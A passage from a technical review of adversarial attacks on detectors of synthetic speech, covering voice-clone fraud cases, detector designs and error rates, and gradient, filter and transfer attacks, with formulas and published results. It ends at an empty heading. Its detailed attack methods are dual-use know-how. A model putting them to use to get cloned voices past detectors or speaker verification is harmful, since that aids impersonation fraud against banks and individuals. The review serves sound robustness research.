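# Adaptive attacks on detectors of synthetic speech, and what robustness can be guaranteed

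## Synthetic speech, its detectors and their attackers

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer produces, either from text (text-to-speech) or by converting a recording of one speaker into another speaker's voice (voice conversion). Current systems can copy a particular person's voice, and fraudsters use these copies to impersonate people on the telephone. Companies and researchers have responded by building detectors, which classify a recording as synthetic or bona fide, meaning a genuine recording of a human voice. The speech literature often calls a detector a countermeasure. An attacker can study a detector and modify a synthetic recording until the detector classifies it as bona fide.

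In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller using a cloned version of the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, Fideuram has since recovered about €53 million, and some €36 million is still missing. Reuters mentions no detector on the call, but if there had been one, the callers would have had reason to try to defeat it.

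Such frauds go back at least to 2019, when criminals cloned a German chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*). Attackers have motives besides money. Someone who circulates an invented recording of a politician wants it to pass a platform's or newsroom's checks. A politician caught on a genuine recording would gain if a detector flagged it as fake.

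### How machines produce speech, and the traces they leave

Many text-to-speech systems work in two stages. An acoustic model reads the text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the sequence of values that a loudspeaker plays. To clone a voice, the system also converts a sample of the target's speech into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, which the acoustic model uses to predict the spectrogram. A few seconds of audio are enough for current commercial services, according to *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025). Some newer systems replace the spectrogram with the symbols of a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into a string of discrete symbols and rebuilds the sound from them. A language model predicts these symbols much as a chatbot predicts words.

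Each stage can leave traces. A spectrogram usually records energy and discards phase, the alignment of the component waves, so the vocoder has to generate the phase itself. It also has to expand a coarse spectrogram into many thousands of samples per second, which can leave faint regular patterns in the spectrum. An acoustic model may get the rhythm or the breathing slightly wrong. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these traces vary from one kind of system to the next. Similar traces also look different after compression or a change of microphone. A detector that has learned the traces of one vocoder may therefore have learned little about those of another.

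### How detectors work

The older approach uses hand-designed features, so the designer has to guess in advance where the traces of synthesis lie. A common choice is the linear-frequency cepstral coefficient, or LFCC. The software cuts the recording into short frames, measures the energy in evenly spaced frequency bands, and compresses the result into a few dozen numbers per frame. A small convolutional network, often LCNN, then classifies the sequence. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2025) tested a version of LFCC with 60 numbers per frame.

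Raw-waveform networks take the audio samples themselves as input. RawNet2 passes the waveform through a bank of band-pass filters, convolutional layers, and then a recurrent layer that tracks how the signal changes over time. AASIST treats frequency regions and time segments as nodes of a graph and learns which relations between them indicate a fake. It has about 0.3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

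Most strong detectors are now built on a large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Developers first train the speech model on large amounts of unlabelled speech, typically by hiding parts of the signal and having the network predict them. This is called self-supervised learning because the training targets come from the audio itself. Developers then attach a classifier and train it on labelled recordings, often together with the speech model. Wav2vec 2.0 combined with AASIST has about 318 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as AASIST alone.

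Detectors of all these kinds commonly work on about four seconds of audio, which is 64,000 samples at 16,000 per second, and an attacker who can alter the file can change any of those samples.

### Error rates and rare fakes

A detector gives each recording *x* a score *s*(*x*), higher when the recording seems more likely to be synthetic, and flags it when the score reaches a threshold *t*. The false-positive rate α is the share of genuine clips that it flags, and the false-negative rate β is the share of synthetic clips that it fails to flag. Raising *t* lowers α and raises β. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of α and β at the threshold where they are equal. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

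The EER is convenient for comparing systems, but it makes them look more accurate than they would be in use. Evaluators choose its threshold separately for each test set, using the correct labels, while a bank has to fix one threshold in advance for every caller. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, therefore also reports a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for all 14 of its test sets. One detector has an average EER of 14.2% but a pooled EER of 20.1%.

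Nor does the EER reflect how rare fakes are. Suppose that a bank receives a million calls, that 1 in 1,000 is synthetic, and that both error rates are 5%. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 synthetic calls. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 genuine ones, which is 49,950. Of 50,900 flagged calls, 950 are fake, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of synthetic calls, the share of flagged calls that are fake is

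π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

When fakes are rare, this fraction depends mainly on α. For nine in ten flagged calls to be fake with β at 5%, the detector can flag only about one in 9,500 genuine calls. A bank can accept a lower share of fakes among flagged calls if a flag only prompts staff to call the customer back, but it cannot block callers based on flags that are wrong 98 times in 100.

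### How well current detectors do

People are a poor substitute for machine detectors. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments and recognised 71.2% of the fakes, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings. In a 2021 study, the figure for genuine recordings was 72.7%. The machine detector in the 2026 comparison was right 94.5% of the time.

Detectors appear to do even better on the research community's standard tests. Most of these tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges whose 2019 edition has also supplied much of the training data. In-the-Wild instead consists of clips of celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites. The figures below are EERs in per cent. Those for *Teffic-Audio* come from its makers, and the others come from Dowerah and colleagues.

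| Detector | Type | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | raw waveform | 4.59 | 49.0 |
| AASIST | raw waveform | 0.82 | 43.0 |
| WavLM with a speaker-recognition classifier | self-supervised | 0.76 | 34.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | self-supervised | 0.22 | 11.2 |
| *Teffic-Audio* | self-supervised, broad training data | 0.24 | 1.3 |

The first four detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes come from systems of 2018 and earlier. Much of the collapse in their performance is due to this training data. When Lin and colleagues retrained AASIST, a small network, on their own mixture of old and new fakes with added noise, reverberation and compression, its EER on In-the-Wild fell from 43% to 2.2%, but its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 16.2%. Their large model does well on both and has a pooled EER of 1.45% over the 14 test sets, although its training data include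 the training portions of some of those benchmarks.

A detector can have a low EER without having learned much about forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained only a linear classifier on top of an unchanged general speech model. This reached an EER of 4.78% on ASVspoof 2019, better than four of the five best single systems reported in the challenge. On 84 newer English-language generators, the same method caught 89% of fakes on average. The rate ranged from 39% to 100% across generators, and an attacker can choose the generator with the lowest rate.

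The most recent comparison of commercial products is the October 2026 release of a benchmark by the company Podonos, which keeps its labels private and scores each system at the threshold its vendor ships. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) describe the results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their company's two models lead the table, so the spread of scores is more informative than the ranking. The 18 commercial entries ranged in accuracy from 71.3% to 99.93% on 4,524 short English clips. The leaders flagged 0.1% of genuine clips and missed almost no fakes. At those rates, about half the flagged calls among the bank's million would be fake. Other products made mostly one kind of error. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the genuine speech that it accepted for scoring. The old academic detectors scored about 50%,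 and one of them, LCNN with LFCC features, did so by calling every clip fake.

These clips are cleaner than phone-call audio. Half are genuine recordings from three well-known public collections, which vendors may well have used in training. Podonos has also made telephone versions of the test, with the narrow frequency band and compression of real networks, but had published no results on them as of the October release.

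Detectors do worse on recordings that real users found suspicious. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of such audio, flagged during 2024, in 42 languages. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is guessing. Open-source audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to the review of the field in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). If anything, the labelling favoured the products, since analysts settled some doubtful clips partly by checking whether at least two commercial detectors classified them as fake. The versions tested date from December 2024, and today's best would probably do better.

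### What the attacker can choose

None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts to the detector. Kamel and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows, how the sound reaches its target, and how broadly one attack carries over to other speakers and recordings. The table uses the first two criteria and adds the attacker's goal and the constraints on the result.

| Choice | Option | What it means for the attack |
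|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass a fake as genuine | The usual aim in fraud and disinformation |
| | Pass the detector and speaker verification together | The fake must also match the victim's stored voiceprint |
| | Get a genuine recording flagged | Discredits real evidence, or swamps staff with false alarms |
| Knowledge | White-box | The attacker holds the detector's parameters and can compute how each change to the waveform moves the score |
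| | Substitute model | The attacker works on a similar detector and hopes that the result transfers |
| | Queries | The attacker submits clips to the real detector and reads its verdicts |
| | None | The attacker applies changes that tend to trouble detectors in general |
| Channel | File | The detector receives exactly the samples that the attacker made |
| | Telephone | The network cuts high frequencies and compresses the sound, which may erase fine changes |
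| | Air | A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone reshape the sound |
| Constraint | Intelligible speech | The listener must understand the words |
| | The victim's voice | The listener, or a speaker-verification system, must still recognise the person |

Speaker verification, which appears twice in the table, is easy to confuse with detection. Verification checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, as when a bank that lets customers log in by voice compares the caller with a stored sample, while detection checks whether a human produced the sound at all. A good clone does well on verification because its makers designed it to resemble the target, so the detector is the attacker's main obstacle.

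Researchers usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, a cap on how far the waveform may change, so that the change stays hard to hear. Real attackers may have more room than this. Listeners are used to hiss and echo on telephone lines, and the lawyer's voice at Fideuram had to convince only one man in one conversation. But the channel can also hinder an attack. Kamel and colleagues find that small computed perturbations work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail when played through a loudspeaker.

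### Why unmodified fakes are a weak test

Processing synthetic speech can make it much harder to detect. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, tested entrants' detectors on audio the entrants had never seen, from 13 speech generators and 21 sources of genuine speech. The best team, from the Politecnico di Milano, caught 79% of the unmodified fakes. It caught 67% when the organisers compressed, resampled or otherwise processed the fakes, and 39% when they added car noise or reverberation, or played the fakes through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips passed, fell from 0.87 to 0.80 to 0.66. The organisers chose these treatments without consulting any entrant's detector, so the figures apply to an attacker who does not tailor the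 processing to a particular detector.

A benchmark estimates the probability that a random fake *x* passes the detector. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack after learning how the detector works, needs only one passing version among all the variants of *x* that keep the words and the voice and can be transmitted through the channel. Since these variants include *x* itself, an attacker who searches them all succeeds at least as often as the benchmark's false-negative rate. The benchmark gives no upper bound on the attacker's success rate.

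An attacker can get past a detector without modifying any audio by generating clips until one passes. If a detector misses 5% of the clips from some generator, and the attacker can check each clip before using it, 60 attempts at the same sentence would yield at least one passing clip with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, assuming the misses were independent. In practice they are not quite independent, and repetition gains nothing if the detector catches everything the generator makes. Still, a bank can infer very little about its exposure to repeated attempts from a 5% miss rate in a benchmark.

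Including adversarial attacks in the test set helps only partly. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the first challenge in its series to include them, whose contributors generated and tested their fakes with surrogate detectors. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the model of that name had an EER of 0.14% on this set and detected 15 of the 16 attacks, including both adversarial filters, at least 99.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model resists those filters, but they date from 2024 and nobody tuned them to a model released two years later.

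### Three ways to establish where a recording came from

A detector judges from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the recording, but it works only while synthetic speech differs from human speech in some way it can measure. Watermarking relies on the generator's operator, who hides a signal in all the audio the generator produces so that a matching decoder can recognise it later. A fraudster can avoid this check by using a generator that adds no watermark. Signing is for genuine recordings, to which a recording device, publisher or telephone company attaches a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify. A valid signature shows who vouched for the recording and that nobody has altered it since. Most genuine recordings are unsigned, so a missing signature does not prove that a recording is fake.

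## Perturbations computed from a detector the attacker can inspect

RawNet2, AASIST and several self-supervised detectors are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and read every parameter. The attacker can then change every audio sample of a fake in whichever direction raises its bona fide score. Companies keep the parameters of commercial detectors private, but an attacker may still fool them, because perturbations computed on one detector sometimes work on another.

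### The optimisation problem

Let *x* be a synthetic recording, stored as a list of sample values between −1 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes that the attacker makes to it. Most detectors end by computing two numbers, one for each class, and the difference between them is the bona fide score:

*b*(*x*) = *Z*_bona(*x*) − *Z*_synthetic(*x*).

This is the score *s*(*x*) from the previous section with its sign reversed. The attacker tries to solve

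maximise *b*(*x* + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

while keeping every sample between −1 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which reflects their total energy. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) states the problem for audio in this way, and also considers attackers who look for the smallest change that gets a fake through. In both cases the attacker starts from an existing fake, so the attack is cheap and needs no new speech generator.

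Neither norm measures how audible a change is. A change of 0.002 per sample may be inaudible under a loud vowel and audible as hiss in the pause after it, but its maximum norm is the same in both cases.

### One step along the gradient

The attacker's main tool is the gradient ∇*b*(*x*), which gives, for each sample, the rate at which the score rises as that sample increases. Attackers compute it by backpropagation. Developers use the same method in training to adjust the detector's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording.

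The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, uses the gradient once:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*b*(*x*)).

The attacker adds ε to every sample whose increase would raise the score and subtracts ε from every other sample. The original formula uses the gradient of the training loss instead of the score. With two classes, the loss on a synthetic clip is log(1 + e^*b*), which rises whenever *b* rises, so the two gradients have the same signs.

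A simple linear detector shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose that *b*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the 64,000 samples in four seconds of audio, and that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one sample by 0.002 moves the score by 0.00002. But if the attacker gives every change the same sign as its weight, all 64,000 contributions add up:

64,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 1.28.

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows with the square root of the number of samples, so the score moves by only about

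√64,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 ≈ 0.005.

The chosen signs are therefore 253 times (the square root of 64,000) as effective as random ones of the same size. For a recording twice as long, the attacker's gain would double, while the effect of random noise would grow by only about 40%. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general argument that the attacker's gain is the product of the budget, the average size of a weight and the number of inputs.

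The detector converts *b* into a probability, so a difference of 1.28 takes a clip rated 78% likely to be synthetic down to 50%. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the added noise is about 28 decibels quieter than the speech. A clip rated 99.9% likely to be synthetic would need a change of about 0.011 per sample to reach 50%, and that noise would be only 13 decibels quieter than the speech and easy to hear. The weights here are invented, and a detector with larger ones would need smaller changes.

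For a linear classifier, the method finds the best possible attack within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They suggested that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. The straight line from an image to its attacked version crossed many of these pieces, typically more than lines in random directions did. The way many small effects add up still helps explain why the attacks work, but the gradient at the starting point is an unreliable guide to the score further away.

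### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent deals with this by recalculating the gradient after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier's robustness. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*b*(*x*ₖ))),

where α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π brings the result back within the budget. For the maximum norm, Π simply clips each sample. If a sample's original value is 0.100 and ε is 0.002, the attacked value must lie between 0.098 and 0.102, so a step that took it to 0.1023 would end at 0.102.

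Such a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients does much better. The conjecture concerns image networks and remains unproven, and a failed search does not prove that no successful perturbation exists.

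Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem around in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ), where *f*(*x*′) = max(−*b*(*x*′), −κ).

While the detector scores the clip as synthetic, *b* is negative and *f* is positive, so lowering *f* pushes the clip towards the bona fide side. Once *b* reaches κ, *f* stops falling and the attacker can improve the objective only by shrinking δ. With κ = 0 the result lies at the decision boundary, and a larger κ gives a more confident error but requires more distortion. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the distortion grows, so the attacker repeats the search to find the smallest *c* that works.

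The attacked samples must also stay within their legal range, so the attacker can write each one as tanh(*w*), which always lies between −1 and 1, and search over *w*. Carlini and Wagner note that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

The DeepFool attack also looks for a small change. It treats the detector as linear at the current point, calculates the shortest step to the boundary, and takes it. It then repeats the calculation because the detector is not linear.

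### Results on speech detectors

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) made the broadest comparison of these attacks on speech in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*. They trained twelve detectors, six that take the raw waveform and six that take a spectrogram, on three collections of real and fake speech and tested them on five. The table gives the average AUC over the five collections. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real recordings.

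| Treatment of the audio | Raw-waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser sample values | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The ranking of the attacks on the raw-waveform detectors fits their design. Projected gradient descent uses its whole budget to push the score as far as possible, and it raised the average EER to 87%. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are designed to end close to the boundary, where attacked fakes and genuine speech get similar scores, so a successful attack of this kind would produce an AUC near 0.5. An AUC of 0.09 would in principle help a defender, who could treat suspiciously high bona fide scores as a sign of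 tampering, but an attacker who expected this would stop at an ordinary score.

The spectrogram results are harder to trust. On the ASVspoof 5 data, each of the six detectors has exactly the same AUC and EER under all four gradient attacks. The attacks differ so much in strength that these identical scores are very unlikely to reflect their real effects. The scores also affect the averages in the right-hand column.

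Random noise did far more damage than we would expect from the linear example. Uddin and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, which would move the score in that example by only about 0.13. The detectors probably failed because noisy speech differed from their training data, a weakness that an attacker can exploit without any gradient.

The benchmark also does not show how audible the attacks are. The budgets for the fast gradient sign method ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, a fifth of full scale, and the results are not broken down by budget. As a measure of quality, Uddin and colleagues report a mean squared error of up to 0.0098 at the smallest budget. But changing each sample by 0.001 gives a mean squared error of only one millionth, so they must have measured the error on something other than the waveform. The benchmark included none of the stronger self-supervised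 detectors. Even without an attack, its detectors did little better than chance on ASVspoof 5, with average AUCs of 0.58 and 0.62.

*MixedTruth* (2026) tested newer detectors and checked whether the attacked speech was still usable. It attacked its own detector, TruMix, which judges a recording's speech and background sound separately, and Nes2Net-X, the best existing detector in its comparison. It used 20-step projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that need no tuning, with 4,000 attempts for each combination of detector, attack and budget. Against TruMix, the 20-step attack produced the attacker's chosen verdict in 75.48% of attempts at the smallest budget, and more often as the budget grew. Attacks that also preserved the words, the speaker's voice and the sound quality were much harder to achieve. A fraudster needs all of these, so success rates that count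 only the verdict overstate the danger of these attacks.

An earlier, often quoted result has the same problem in a more extreme form. Deep4SNet, a detector from 2021, converts a recording into an image of its histogram, a chart of how often each sample value occurs, and classifies the image. Rabhi, Bakiras and Di Pietro (2024), in *Audio-deepfake detection*, trained a neural network to draw histograms that Deep4SNet would accept as genuine, using the detector's output as the training signal. Deep4SNet's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 0.08%. It accepted 99.91% of the histograms drawn from random noise and 96.3% of those adapted from the histogram of a fake voice command.

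The attack produced images, not sound, and some of the images could not be the histogram of any recording. A histogram also ignores the order of the samples, so a sentence played backwards has the same histogram as the original. Rabhi and colleagues found that Deep4SNet accepted 91.1% of 1,000 clips of plain noise as genuine speech, even without an attack. Their result is strong evidence against using histograms for detection, but weak evidence about detectors that use the waveform.

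### One filter for a whole generator

A perturbation computed sample by sample fits only one recording, so the attacker has to recompute it for every new sentence, which rules out a live conversation. A small shift in time can also spoil it. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by replacing the added noise with a short filter that the attacker computes once for each speech generator and then applies to anything the generator produces.

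A filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it, using the same weights throughout the recording. Its effect resembles that of an equaliser, which makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, and a long filter can also add echo. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … are fakes from one generator and ∗ stands for filtering, the attacker chooses the weights *m* to

maximise Σᵢ *b*(*x*ᵢ ∗ *m*).

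The search follows the gradient, as before, but adjusts only the filter's weights. There may be 513 of these, compared with 64,000 samples in a four-second clip. To protect the speech, the attacker starts with the central weight at 1 and the others small, then resets the central weight to 1 after every update. The filter therefore always passes the original sound through and adds a correction to it. One filter, computed against RawNet2, weakened the sound around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz, which suggests that RawNet2 was detecting that generator's traces at those frequencies.

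Panariello and colleagues computed their filters on half of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation fakes and tested them on the other half. They tried seven filter lengths, from 65 to 4,097 weights. The table gives the highest EER, in per cent, across these lengths. The diagonal entries are for attacks with full access to the detector, and the others are for the same filters tested on a different detector.

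| Filter computed on | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on the self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| Self-supervised detector | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

With full access, the filters raised the EER of every detector several times over, but they transferred unevenly between detectors. Filters computed on AASIST harmed RawNet2 slightly more than RawNet2's own filters did, but the self-supervised detector resisted most of them. Filters computed on the self-supervised detector lowered AASIST's EER from 0.71% to between 0.04% and 0.23%, so an attacker who used one without being able to check the result would have made the fakes easier to catch.

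Longer filters give the attacker more control but also distort the speech more. In informal listening, short filters preserved the speech well, while long ones added noticeable reverberation. At the longest lengths, the speech no longer fooled a speaker-verification system, which defeats the purpose of cloning the voice.

Longer filters did not always fool the detector better, either. Against AASIST, the EER peaked at 513 weights and fell to 6.62% at 4,097. A long filter can reproduce any shorter one if its extra weights are set to zero, so the search must have missed better filters, and the figures understate what an attacker could achieve.

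With 257 weights, the attack raised the EER of the combined detection and speaker verification system from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST as the detector and from 2.62% to 6.96% with RawNet2. With the self-supervised detector, the EER barely changed, from 1.46% to 1.57%. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling this larger detector takes so much distortion that the voice no longer matches the victim's.

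The self-supervised detector looks less secure in a more recent test. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) attacked a detector that combines a large self-supervised model with AASIST, using one filter for all the fakes in each test set, whichever generator had made them. The filter raised the EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. These are averages over filters with 257 and 1,025 weights. Alavi did not limit audible distortion or test speaker verification, so the results do not contradict the earlier finding that the voice may suffer.

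The test was mild in other respects. Alavi stopped the search after 1,500 steps, and on versions of the detector trained to resist filters, tripling the number of steps raised the EER from 32.3% to 36.1%. The 14.0% EER also understates the attack's effect, because it is measured at a threshold where the detector would flag 14% of genuine clips. A bank that kept its pre-attack threshold would still flag only about 0.5% of genuine clips, but more than 14% of the fakes would pass.

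### Filters against speaker verification, and ASVspoof 5

*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar filter to make a fake sound more like the victim to a speaker-verification system, not to fool the detector. It raises the waveform to several powers, passes each power through its own filter and adds up the results. Unlike an ordinary filter, which can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present, this one can create new ones. The attacker adjusts the whole filter separately for each pair of victim and speech generator, to bring the filtered fake's voiceprint, the list of numbers the verification system uses to recognise a speaker, as close as possible to that of the victim's genuine speech.

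Todisco and colleagues computed the filters on one verification system, used a second to choose the best, and tested them on a third. All three accepted more fakes after filtering. But sound quality dropped sharply, with the typical score on an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings falling from between 3 and 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered fakes more easily for nearly every generator. An attacker who must fool both a detector and speaker verification therefore cannot assume that a filter that helps against one will help against the other.

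The ASVspoof 5 challenge used both filters in its evaluation set for detectors, which has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes made by 16 attacks. Wang and colleagues list seven of these attacks as adversarial. Three add a Malafide filter to an existing speech generator, three add Malacopula, and one adds both. The organisers also passed many clips, real and fake, through telephone and music codecs, so a filter's effect had to survive compression. The generator that was least effective at fooling the organisers' speaker-verification system became more dangerous when they added Malacopula.

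The organisers trained the challenge's surrogate detectors (AASIST, RawNet2 and LCNN with LFCC features) on fakes from one group of volunteers. A second group then cloned voices and tuned its generators against these detectors.

Some recent systems still perform poorly on the filtered fakes. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single model that decides whether a clip comes from the claimed speaker, a different speaker or a machine. Six of the seven adversarial attacks were among the fakes it was worst at separating from human speech. The model's three-way task is harder than detection alone, so its errors do not conflict with the near-perfect results of ARCAS 290M on the same filters.

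## Attacks on detectors the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who cannot see a detector's parameters can either compute the perturbation on a substitute detector (a transfer attack) or submit audio to the hidden detector and learn from its outputs (a query attack). A transfer attack requires only computing time and gives the hidden detector's operator no warning, but the attacker does not know in advance whether the clip will pass. A query attack lets the attacker check this, but sometimes takes thousands of submissions.

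### Attacking several substitutes at once

Detectors trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features, which is why perturbations transfer at all. But each detector also has peculiarities, and an attack on a single substitute may exploit those instead. The attacker can reduce this risk by raising the average score of *M* substitutes:

maximise (1/*M*) Σₘ *b*ₘ(*x* + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

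A change raises every term of the sum, instead of only one, when it exploits a weakness shared by all the substitutes rather than a peculiarity of one.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 6% of the brightness range. Perturbations computed on one detector that uses CLIP, a general image model, cut the AUC of two other CLIP-based detectors to 0.04 and 0.08, but two convolutional detectors stayed at 0.93 and 0.94. When the researchers computed the perturbations on all the detectors except the target, the AUC of those two fell to 0.13 and 0.26. The attacker therefore did not need to know what kind of network the target was.

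Eddoubi and colleagues then released 216,000 images perturbed against all seven detectors, for others to use in testing new detectors. Five independently trained detectors had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.93 on the original images and between 0.15 and 0.67 on the perturbed ones. These figures somewhat overstate the danger from a forger, because the researchers perturbed the genuine images as well as the fakes, which moved both groups' scores toward the wrong label. The perturbations also measurably altered the images' structure.

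Attacks can also work on commercial detectors. In 2023, a fake image spread on social media and affected the stock market. The commercial service Sightengine rated it as fake with 70% confidence. After Eddoubi and colleagues added noise computed on an academic detector, Sightengine rated it as real with 91% confidence. The attack required no access to Sightengine's model, but this is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

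### Why average transfer rates mislead

The fullest evidence on transfer comes from detectors of manipulated face images. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 such detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They perturbed 2,000 fake images against each detector, limiting changes to 3% of the brightness range, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

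The two attacks were AutoAttack and a version of Carlini–Wagner that, at each step, optimises over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of initially detected fakes that pass as real after the attack.

| Detector on which the attacker computes the perturbation | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random copies | Better of the two |
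|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 99.78 | 99.96 | |
| Another detector, averaged over all 59 | 7.21 | 19.52 | |
| The best for each image, without the target's close relatives | 29.71 | 62.59 | 64.48 |
| The best for each image, out of all 59 | 91.90 | 90.01 | 96.37 |

The averages are low because most substitutes are poor matches for a given target. Suppose attacks built on nine out of ten substitutes never fool a target, and attacks built on the tenth fool it 70% of the time. The average success rate is 7%, but an attacker who can identify the tenth substitute succeeds 70% of the time.

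Different substitutes also fool the target on different images. If each of the 59 AutoAttack perturbations had an independent 7.21% chance of working on a given image, at least one would work on about 99% of images. In practice, at least one worked on 91.9%, which is not far below that.

"Close relatives" in the table are detectors with the target's architecture, or whose training data include all the target's training fakes. Leaving them out represents an attacker who can copy neither the architecture nor those fakes. Such an attacker still has 30 or 40 substitutes and two attacks, which gives 60 to 80 versions of each image. The 64.48% is the share of images for which at least one version passes. To reach it, the attacker must submit the versions and learn which ones pass, so the attack now requires queries. The figure is therefore an upper limit for an attacker with these substitutes.

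The relevant success rate therefore depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who picks a substitute at random and gets only one attempt has about a 7% or 20% chance of success. One who can test each version on a public checking service has a chance closer to 64%. An attacker who knows something about the target can choose a better substitute without submitting anything. For AutoAttack, sharing the target's architecture raised success by 22 percentage points. For the other attack, shared pretraining raised it by 21 points and shared training data by 19.

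Pretraining matters for speech detectors because many of them are built on the same few public models. An attacker can guess which one a company used, or attack several of them together. Mamede and colleagues suggest that training a detector for its own task does not remove the weaknesses it inherits from pretraining.

Their detectors were fairly weak even without an attack. The average AUC was 0.75 on a test set that mixed all kinds of manipulation, partly because the researchers deliberately trained most detectors on only one kind. Many of the detected fakes may have been close to the threshold, where a small perturbation is enough to make a detector miss them. Better detectors might resist transferred attacks more, although those in *RAID* that scored 0.99 on unperturbed images did not resist the combined attack.

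### Transfer between speech detectors

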